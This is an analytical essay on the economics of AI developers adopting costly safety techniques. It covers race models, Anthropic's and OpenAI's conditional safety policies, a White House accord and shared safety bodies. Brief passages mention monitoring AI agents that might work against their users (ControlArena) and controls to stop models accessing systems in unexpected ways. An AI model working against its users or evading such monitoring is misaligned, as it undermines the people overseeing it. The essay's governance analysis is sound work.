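Two developers may both stay with an old reporting format even though both would be better off switching to a new one together. Neither knows how keen the other is to switch. Whichever moves first pays for the change and, if the other doesn't follow, is left with records that nobody can compare with any others. Each would happily follow the other but isn't keen enough to go first.

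A rival's decision to adopt a technique should affect a developer differently depending on the technique. If only one company needs to debug it, the developer can wait and copy the result later, but if it is a common format, the developer has more reason to join at once.

### Models of the AI race

Economists and AI researchers have also modelled competition between AI developers. These models mostly cover how fast to develop AI or how much to spend on safety, rather than when to adopt a particular technique, but they give some idea of how strongly rivalry discourages caution.

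Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, the resulting disaster gives every team a payoff of zero. Teams also vary in "enmity", which ranges from not minding if a rival succeeds to finding that as bad as a disaster.

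Suppose capability also ranges from 0 to 1, enmity is at its maximum, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues' formula then gives a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60%. If there are two teams at maximum enmity and both know both teams' capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows its rival is close has more to gain from skimping on safety.

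*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their computing between performance and safety, and examines the effect of subsidising one developer. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the favoured developer can win the race while maintaining a high level of safety. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often reduces overall safety. This suggests that the best candidate to adopt an expensive technique first is a developer with a comfortable lead, and that good intentions do little to make up for the lack of one.

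*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate. In its model, three developers each choose what share of their computing to spend on making models more capable, while safety research stays at 5%. They all share the risk of catastrophe, but arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that beats human experts in every scientific field. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

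Gan also calculates that if one developer alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals slow down only partly, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the rule achieves when it binds all three.

In the same model, better safety research leads developers to race faster, which offsets some of its benefit. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge and developers kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. With the faster pace, it falls only to 66%. An early adopter that gives its rivals a cheap, effective safeguard should expect them to trade some of the extra safety for speed.

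None of these figures is a forecast. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the commercial contest so that racing developers spend half their computing on capability research. Much of the result follows from that assumption. The contest accounts for about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, averaged across two methods, but only 44% if the starting probability is 25%. The finding about unilateral restraint is less surprising and easier to believe, because one developer out of three controls only part of the danger.

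Two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether a greater danger would make developers more careful. Tan considers a race in which second place is worth almost nothing and a catastrophe hurts everyone equally. The harm from the catastrophe is then part of the payoff whether a developer goes first or second, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy and doesn't deter anyone, however severe it is.

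*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while a safe level of capability rises steadily. There is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced company is above that level. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, constant racing is not an equilibrium, but the companies can sustain "pacing", in which they slow down to stay at the safe level. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

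In one of their examples from this middle range, a company with a small lead slows down. If its rival catches up and then also slows, both stay safe from then on. If the rival never slows, the leader gives up its lead for only a short period of safety and earns about 1.5% less than by racing throughout. So even a small expected loss can keep a company racing when it doesn't trust its rival.

The two models reach different conclusions because they are built on different assumptions about what happens when one company holds back. In Tan's race, the rival deploys anyway, so holding back doesn't improve safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader sets the level of risk, so slowing down makes everyone safer, at least for a while. The same difference matters to a developer deciding whether to adopt a safety technique. If its model is the most capable one available, a safeguard may remove a danger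 that exists nowhere else. If three rivals offer equally capable models without the safeguard, adopting it mainly produces knowledge about the technique.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. This is a reason to adopt early, since an early adopter can speed up that progress for everyone. But in their model safety improves by itself, at no cost to either company. None of these models includes a technique that gets cheaper with use, so they can't be used to decide who should go first.

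### What the first adopter can gain

Competition can increase spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Bad advice harms the agencies, so each has a reason to pay for extra safety training. Competition makes them spend more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because an agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from the others.

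The provider's incentives are weaker. It invests in safety because businesses will pay more for a safer model, but it has to bargain over the price and keeps only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little. Having more business customers raises its spending on safety, since one round of training serves them all. Stronger competition among a fixed number of customers can lower that spending, at least when the provider charges by the token.

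Tsoy's result covers everyday errors that businesses notice and dislike, not catastrophic risks. It also assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful, so it leaves out the false positives that trouble early adopters most. Waiting may be a commercial mistake for a technique that stops a chatbot from inventing refund policies, but a travel agency has no commercial reason to pay for a safeguard against biological weapons.

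Going first can still pay if the early adopter keeps some of what it learns. Suppose it cuts its overhead to 1% after a year, while a rival that copies the published method manages only 5% because it lacks the data and experienced staff. If inference spending stays at $1 billion a year, the early adopter saves $40 million a year relative to the rival and needs about six years to recover the $237 million it spent in the first year. If spending doubles every year, it recovers the money in two years. The rival would probably close the gap sooner than that, especially if the early adopter published its methods in detail.

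The best evidence that a developer has gained by going first comes from its later work. Anthropic's later classifiers took far less compute to run, and OpenAI's alignment work went faster after GPT-3, but neither company has shown that it did better than a rival that waited.

Trust is harder to measure. A hospital or bank may well prefer a supplier with a record of caution, but suppliers also differ in price, quality and sales staff, so a large contract is weak evidence that the buyer valued caution. Fable 5's strict biology safeguards seem to have reduced goodwill toward Anthropic somewhat, at least among users who ran into them. Praise may also be a weak motive when helping is expensive. In Bergstrom and colleagues' experiment, naming donors raised the share of eager volunteers from 22% to 36% when helping cost $1. When it cost $4, the share rose only from 15% to 19%, a difference well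 within the margin of error.

An early adopter may also shape the standard that others later have to meet. When a regulator or an industry body wants to write a rule, it will look at existing practice, and the early adopter can explain what works and what it costs. If the rule resembles the early adopter's design, only its rivals have to rebuild their systems. But the rule may follow a different design, and then the early adopter has to rebuild too. Demonstrating this advantage would require a case in which one developer's safeguard became the rule and its rivals paid more to comply than it did. Even then, the public might not benefit, because the design that best suits the first company may not be the safest.

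### Questions to answer before choosing

A developer can settle many of the questions about whether to adopt now or wait without game theory, if it writes down its answers before the argument about the launch date begins.

- What exactly is it waiting for? "A false positive rate below 0.1% on biology questions" is an answer. "The technology to mature" is not.
- Who is going to produce that, and by when? It should name the company or research group and put a probability on it. If the answer is "the field", the probability is probably lower than it feels.
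- What will a year without the technique cost, and who will bear it? The developer should record its own losses separately from everybody else's, because its commercial staff will tend to count only the former.
- Is there a cheaper way to start, such as a slice of traffic or the company's internal systems?
- Does the technique work if only this company uses it? If not, it needs partners more than it needs courage.
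- How much of what it learns will rivals be able to copy, and how soon?
- How hard would it be to stop? A developer can try a reversible technique on weaker evidence.

Waiting is sometimes justified. For example, if a rival is already running a trial and has promised to publish the results in three months, and the risk in the meantime is small, there is little point in duplicating the trial.

A developer that is waiting only because others are waiting explains its delay by talking about competitors and hardly mentions the technique. It has set no date to review the decision and has no test result in mind that would change it. When someone fixes the fault it complained about, it finds another. It also has nobody working on the technique, whereas a developer that wanted better information would probably spend a little money to get it.

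A developer can most simply check whether it is waiting for the technique to improve by imagining that its main rival announces tomorrow that it has adopted the technique, but publishes nothing about how. The developer would learn nothing about how well the technique works or how to make it cheaper, so if it would then adopt the technique, it wasn't waiting for improvements.

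## Agreeing with rivals to adopt together

A developer may be willing to adopt an expensive safety technique if its main rivals do too. It can tell them so with a conditional commitment, a promise to adopt a measure if, or for as long as, named rivals do the same. Such a promise can remove the penalty for going first, but only if rivals believe it.

### How the promise changes the decision

Suppose two developers, A and B, are considering a safeguard that costs each adopter $100 million a year to run. If only one adopts it, that developer loses $150 million a year of business to the other because the safeguard annoys some users. Each adoption is also worth $65 million a year to each developer, because an accident at either one would hurt the whole industry. The table shows what each gains or loses, in millions of dollars a year.

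| | B adopts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | A +30, B +30 | A −185, B +215 |
| A waits | A +215, B −185 | A 0, B 0 |

A earns more by waiting whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore wait and gain nothing, although each would be $30 million better off if both adopted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is harsher than the volunteer's dilemma, in which a developer wants to adopt if nobody else will.

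Now suppose A makes a binding promise to adopt the safeguard if B does, and otherwise to wait. B can no longer gain $215 million at A's expense. It gets $30 million if it adopts and nothing if it doesn't, so it adopts, and A never risks losing $185 million.

A promise to adopt a technique if a rival does works only if it has a clear trigger. "If B adopts comparable safeguards" is a poor trigger because B can claim, over A's objections, that a much lighter version is comparable. "If B screens all its traffic for biological weapons requests and publishes the results of outside attacks on its classifier" leaves less to argue about.

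A also has to be able to see quickly what B does. If A needs six months to confirm that B has adopted the safeguard, B spends those months as the only adopter and ends the first year $77.5 million down. At $30 million a year, it then needs more than two and a half years to recover. To break even within the first year, B needs A to follow within about seven weeks. Users notice a classifier within days, but outsiders can't see whether a company monitors its internal AI agents.

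Breaking the promise must also carry a penalty. Once both developers have adopted, B could quietly switch its safeguard off. If A takes three months to notice and then stops too, B gains about $46 million but gives up $30 million a year afterwards. Cheating is profitable for a company that cares little about what happens more than two years ahead, unless it also faces a fine, a lost contract or serious embarrassment.

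If B places no value on the safeguard, joint adoption only costs it $100 million a year, so it has no reason to accept A's offer, even if A is certain to keep its promise.

### Anthropic's split between plans and recommendations

The most detailed conditional promises by an AI developer are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions, from 2023 on, listed the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level of AI capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

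Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on several developers, and if one paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

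Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its plans for familiar dangers are fairly modest. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It also expects to meet the industry recommendation for these models.

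The gap is widest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, and test its models' alignment systematically. The industry recommendation, which Anthropic doesn't promise to meet alone, is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own insiders, including the chief executive, couldn't either.

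Under the recommendation, joint adoption can make safety cheaper because developers that all follow a credible industry-wide regime would not have to guard against stealing each other's models. They would still have to defend against everyone else, but would have fewer well-funded attackers to plan for.

Anthropic publishes its plans as goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and reports whether it has met them. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, almost three months early, Anthropic completed an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers. The goal was for the system to match or beat everything that participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards people for finding such weaknesses, could find together. This test is clear and ambitious, but Anthropic both chose it and judged the result.

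### The three promises about competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out three scenarios in which competitors' behaviour would bind Anthropic to do more.

| Scenario | What has to be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
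| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at comparable or lower effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

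None of these covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards, or in which nobody can tell how good the safeguards are. Frontier developers are most likely to find themselves in this kind of race. Anthropic could still choose to hold back in one, but it hasn't promised to, which is consistent with its reasoning about collective action.

Another weakness of Anthropic's promise to match competitors with strong safety measures is that it only requires Anthropic to follow. If every developer made the same promise, they could all keep it while racing, since none would have to act until the others had. One developer has to promise to go first, or they all have to agree on a date to start.

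Anthropic calls these commitments "high-level and limited" and concedes that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. In those cases it will use its best judgment, so the company that a delay would hurt also decides whether one is required. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy if its board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help govern the company. A rival deciding whether to spend $100 million in reliance on these promises would probably want firmer ones.

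Such a promise might read: "From 1 June we will monitor every action our AI agents take inside the company, for as long as at least three of these five competitors do the same, confirmed each quarter by an outside auditor." With a threshold of three out of five, a single holdout can't release everyone else from the promise, as it could if the condition were "all competitors".

### Who pays for the first demonstration

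General upleveling is the promise most relevant to immature techniques, because it doesn't depend on anyone having a highly capable model. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund warmly welcome this promise as support for a "race to the top" and encourage other companies to copy it.

The competitor still bears the burden of the first demonstration. It has to develop the safeguard, run it while it is at its worst, and reveal enough to give Anthropic strong evidence that it works. Revealing this exposes the competitor in the same way that publishing the safeguard's faults would.

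The cost condition is hard to apply because Anthropic's own overhead changes. Suppose a rival had made the same promise to match Anthropic in 2025, when Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of inference. The rival would have had to try if it could match them for roughly the same overhead. A year later, Anthropic had cut its overhead to about 1%. A rival that could manage only 5% might then have argued that its cost was not comparable, even though 5% is far less than it would have had to accept the year before.

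The better the early adopter gets at running its safeguard, the easier it is for others to escape the clause, unless the early adopter shares its methods. It can keep them bound by publishing its data and code, but then it has paid for the technique and given it away. In return, if its competitors have to match the safeguard, they can no longer win its customers by going without it.

The clause sets no upper limit on cost. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. If that monitoring reduced the relevant risks significantly more than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could match it with a similar overhead, the clause would commit Anthropic to making a significant effort to do so. Anthropic could still release models in the meantime.

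### What Anthropic has changed since February

Anthropic had revised the policy four times by July. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and keeps the three promises about competitors word for word. The most important changes affect what triggers those promises and what Anthropic may do when they don't apply.

Under version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, a model has to cross a threshold for automated AI research, which can happen in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and twice the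 fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

Version 3.4 also clarifies that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if Anthropic believed progress would have been far slower without AI. This makes the threshold more precise, but outsiders still can't check whether it has been crossed without Anthropic's internal data.

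Readers of version 3.0 wondered whether Anthropic could still pause when none of the scenarios applied. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it had always been free to pause, and made this explicit in version 3.1. The current appendix says the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases the promises don't cover. The other changes mostly concern how Anthropic reports on risk and who reviews those reports. Version 3.2, for instance, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review.

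In an amended S-1 of 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, describes this as activating part of the policy. Meeting the threshold arguably satisfies half of the "Anthropic in the lead" scenario. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which would be difficult to establish with OpenAI so close.

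### Promises to go lower

A clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI, works in the other direction. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

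Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after it was published and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on existential risks. According to Constantin, OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, so the clause may change. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement when the company judged on 1 September that its Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

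Google DeepMind took a similar position in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole field and made its own adoption of them depend partly on whether comparable developers adopted similar ones.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's earlier policy also had an escape clause. In the first version, it covered only an extreme emergency. Anthropic later broadened it to allow lowering its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic's promises were therefore always conditional in principle, and version 3.0 mainly changed the default.

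| Policy | Starting point | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic before February 2026 | Strong safeguards | Down, if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
| Anthropic since February 2026 | Safeguards Anthropic can manage alone | Up, if rivals have strong ones or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Strong safeguards | Down, if a rival releases a risky system without them |

The starting point would matter much less if developers had perfect information about one another, but they usually know little about their rivals' safeguards. Without evidence about its rivals, a company that starts with high safeguards has to keep them, while one that starts low can carry on without them. Starting high is therefore safer for the public but more expensive for the company.

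A clause like OpenAI's lets a developer try an expensive safeguard early, knowing that it may cut back if a rival uses weaker safeguards. But one careless company could then lead all the others to loosen theirs. If each of them stays only slightly more protective than the careless company, they may all end up much less protective than they were.

### The dispute over conditional promises

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, has defended it as correcting a flawed design. Part of the argument, as Williams and Freund set it out, is that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to make that declaration, which could have misled the public about the risk. Karnofsky also argued that nobody can currently meet the highest security standards,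 and that sufficient regulation didn't look likely.

Karnofsky doesn't see the race as a problem that companies can solve by coordinating. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. These companies resemble the version of developer B that places no value on the safeguard. He expected fairly little even from the new promises about competitors, because a company can rarely know how well its rivals are protected.

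Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to see it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it won't keep. They worry about the 11 other companies with similar frameworks, many of which modelled theirs on Anthropic's and might use its change of mind as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic at least added regular public Risk Reports and the Roadmap, but an imitator could drop the promise to pause without adding anything.

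OpenAI's rewrite is at best weak evidence for this worry, because the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives other reasons why OpenAI tightened its safeguards last summer: a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's abilities.

Williams and Freund also think that if Anthropic believes no company can solve the problem alone, it should push harder for regulation. They add that it could have made more commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

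Other critics are much harsher. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement of 18 November 2026 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited its decision in February to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely all to want those commitments restored. Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute also criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll. Mowshowitz (2026) is milder in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He credits the company with bold stands at substantial cost but still considers its safety culture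 inadequate.

The timing supports the critics' case. Williams and Freund say the new threshold for AI research closely resembled the highest one in the old policy, and Anthropic said it had met the revised version less than nine months after dropping its promise to pause. If Anthropic had kept the old policy, it could probably have used the escape clause, given how close its rivals are. But it would have had to do so openly, and it had said it would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Version 3.0 keeps some of that pressure. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it has to explain what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument about rivals plays a major role, its board and the Trust must approve the report.

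Anthropic has since held back voluntarily. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 30 November 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. A pause on release costs the company sales, but unlike a pause on training, it doesn't stop the company from building stronger models.

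OpenAI went further in one respect by temporarily stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models to improve safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org. OpenAI described the decision as putting it at a competitive disadvantage, the summary reports. These pauses are evidence that a leading developer may slow down alone, but they provide less evidence about how long it could do so.

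OpenAI now wants developers to share a set of thresholds and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before continuing. It proposes to judge when a model reaches a threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, and has decided to publish how its own models' scores have changed over time. Rivals could then compare a number, which a label like "highly capable" doesn't give them. OpenAI wants the first check to be about monitorability, but has left open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass the check.

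### Setting a common date

Developers can all adopt a technique on the same day so that none has to go first. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord on AI safety that contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on when they met with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

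| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

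With common dates, neither developer in the example of A and B spends six months as the only adopter. No finance director can argue for waiting to see whether a competitor hires an auditor, because the competitor has to hire one by the same day. The dates also make it easy to see who is late, because anyone can ask each company on 1 January for the name of its auditor.

It is less clear what the companies must do by those dates. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a firm can hire one on 31 December, give it a narrow question and wait years for the answer. The minimum standards are internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different one. The company with the weakest standard would meet the same deadline at the lowest cost, and the most careful company would again be at a disadvantage.

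The pledges are also voluntary. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord carries no penalties for missing a deadline. A company that misses one will face awkward questions from journalists and perhaps from the White House, whose goodwill matters a lot to all six. This pressure may get a company to hire an auditor, but it seems unlikely to make the company accept an audit that delays its best model.

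The accord also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer, so customers who dislike the new controls can buy from them instead. The six companies in the accord may struggle to find good auditors at such short notice. Anthropic wrote in its policy that there were no well-established organisations for outside reviews of its Risk Reports, and six companies are looking for something similar in the same month.

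Rivals that adopt an immature technique on the same day also can't learn from each other's mistakes. Suppose six developers each face the classifier costs worked out earlier: $237 million in the first year, or $10 million once somebody has spent a year improving the technique. Adopting together would cost the six about $1.48 billion over two years, compared with about $300 million if one went first and the other five copied it a year later.

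The extra $1.2 billion buys another year of protection for five developers' models. That may well be worth it if the danger is serious and the technique is known to help. If the benefit is still uncertain, the six developers could agree that one of them will try the technique for a year and that the others will adopt it on a fixed date if it passes a stated test. All six would split the tester's first-year bill of $237 million, paying about $40 million each.

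## Sharing the cost through common tools and bodies

If six developers split one company's $237 million bill for testing a classifier, somebody has to collect the money, check the tester's accounts and decide who may use the results. Competitors can give this job to a consortium, a body they fund jointly to build tools, share findings or set standards. A consortium can also take on the more modest job of building things that every member needs but none wants to pay for alone.

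### What developers can pool

A shared body can take over some of the costs of a safety technique, but never all of them.

| | What a shared body can pay for | What each developer still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Test suites | Writing the questions, building the test environment, having experts check the answers | Computing to run the tests, staff to interpret the results |
| Monitoring software | The code, and example records of misbehaviour to test it on | Running it on every action, setting its threshold, responding to alarms |
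| Incident data | A common format, a secure database, analysts | Investigating its own incidents, and any embarrassment if a report leaks |
| Auditor training | Courses, exams, a list of qualified auditors | The audit itself, and the staff time it takes up |

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) adds computing power to the list, since smaller developers may not have enough for thorough tests. It also suggests that developers could build models together purely for safety research.

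How much a consortium saves its members depends mostly on how much of the total cost is development, which they can share. Suppose a monitoring tool costs $30 million to develop, $5 million to fit to one company's models, and $60 million a year in computing and lost sales. A developer working alone pays $95 million in the first year. In a consortium of six, it pays $5 million towards development, perhaps $1 million for administration, and the full $65 million for fitting, computing and lost sales. That comes to $71 million, a saving of about 25%. If the tool were a test suite that cost only $5 million a year to run, the first-year bill would fall from $40 million to $16 million, a saving of 60%.

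Consortia therefore reduce the cost of tests more than the cost of safeguards, at least at first. The 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers was a running cost, so sharing the engineering costs would not have reduced it. Developers can share a better design, but a rival would have to train its own probe because Anthropic's works on numbers from inside Anthropic's model. The rival could reuse the training method and perhaps the training data.

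A list of harmless topics would be easier to share, since any other developer with a biology classifier presumably needs much the same list that Anthropic wrote for Fable 5. A common list would cost little by these companies' standards and would spare many students and patients from having harmless questions flagged.

Pooling can also expose every developer to the same weaknesses. Felstead is right that joint testing catches faults that one company would miss, but if every developer relies on the same test suite, they will all miss whatever it leaves out. Similarly, an attacker who finds a way past a shared classifier can use it against every company that relies on that classifier. It's probably better for companies to share test material and records of failures but build their own defences.

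### Fees, ownership and the duty to use the results

The founders of a consortium have to settle who pays, who owns what it produces, and whether members have to use it.

Equal fees are simple but keep small companies out. If six members split a $60 million budget equally, each pays $10 million, which is a small sum for Google but a large one for a start-up. Fees in proportion to spending on inference are fairer, but a member that pays 40% of the budget will want more than one vote in six. Members can also contribute staff or code, but they tend to argue about the code's value.

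If one member tests a technique for the rest, refunding whatever it spends gives it no reason to be economical. A fixed price would be better, payable when the tester delivers items agreed in advance, such as the code, the false positive rate on several kinds of traffic, and a record of every fault it found. The tester will be most reluctant to share the record of faults, which its rivals need most.

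If the consortium publishes everything, companies that paid nothing can use it too, which is good for safety but makes fees harder to collect. In the example of the $30 million tool, a member that leaves saves about $6 million and can still download the result, as long as the other five keep paying. A members-only licence removes this incentive to leave but shuts out the small developers who most need help. Some material has to stay restricted anyway, because a dataset of successful attacks on a biological weapons classifier also shows attackers how to get past it. A sensible compromise is to publish the software and share the dangerous data only with those who can keep it secure, whether or not they are members.

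Whether members must use the shared tools matters more than the other two questions. A member that pays its fee but doesn't have to adopt anything is in nearly the same position as before, waiting for someone else to switch the safeguard on first. Members could instead promise to deploy whatever the consortium approves. That solves the problem of going first, but it raises legal difficulties, and few companies will let their rivals vote on their products. As a middle option, members could publish which shared tools they use and explain why they don't use the others. This costs almost nothing and gives journalists and customers something to ask about.

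### The AI bodies that already exist

Three existing arrangements give some idea of what developers and governments will pay for.

| | Who pays | Known funding | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund (Frontier Model Forum) | Developers and philanthropists | More than $10 million at launch | Grants for outside research |
| Inspect (UK AI Security Institute) | British taxpayers | Part of a budget that began at £100 million | Free software for testing models |
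| ROOST | Technology companies and philanthropists | More than $27 million for its first four years | Free software for online safety |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members discuss good practice and, since March 2025, have had an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses. As Felstead noted, the Forum has published very few details of how the sharing works, so outsiders can't easily judge how useful it has been. The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers. It opened with $10 million, less than a twentieth of the $237 million classifier bill, so it can pay for research into immature techniques but can't cover the cost of adopting one.

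Inspect is a better example of a shared tool. The UK institute released it as open-source software in May 2024. It gives a model tasks and a closed environment to work in, scores the answers and keeps records. Other people can then run the same test on a different model. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, replaced its own testing software with Inspect, which is fairly strong evidence of Inspect's value because METR already had something that worked. The institute and Redwood Research have also built ControlArena on top of Inspect, for experiments on monitoring AI agents that might be working against their users. Inspect shows that one funder can supply a tool for everybody without first settling how to divide the cost, though none of this shows that it has made a product safer.

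ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) began in February 2025 with support from OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and several philanthropic funders. Most of its work is on moderation, the removal of harmful material from online platforms. Discord contributed Osprey, the system it had built to detect abuse on its service, and the social network Bluesky adopted it. In October 2025 OpenAI, with ROOST's help, released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of free models that classify text according to a written policy the user supplies. A small company can use these models without paying to develop them, but it still has to write the policy, run the models and deal with their mistakes.

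Discord debugged Osprey on its own users before giving it away. Safety tools may most often spread this way. It helps later adopters a great deal, but the first adopter gains at most a better reputation.

### The proposed standards authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a much more ambitious body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, is funded by them and is supervised by a government agency. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would hand over their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Constantin's *Hassabis wants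 a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reports that Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry if needed.

He expected most of the money to come from industry, because the tests would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

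The companies had wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised the president against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). By late September the three were planning to go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch the body at the end of the year or early in 2027 and had not said what enforcement powers it would have (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

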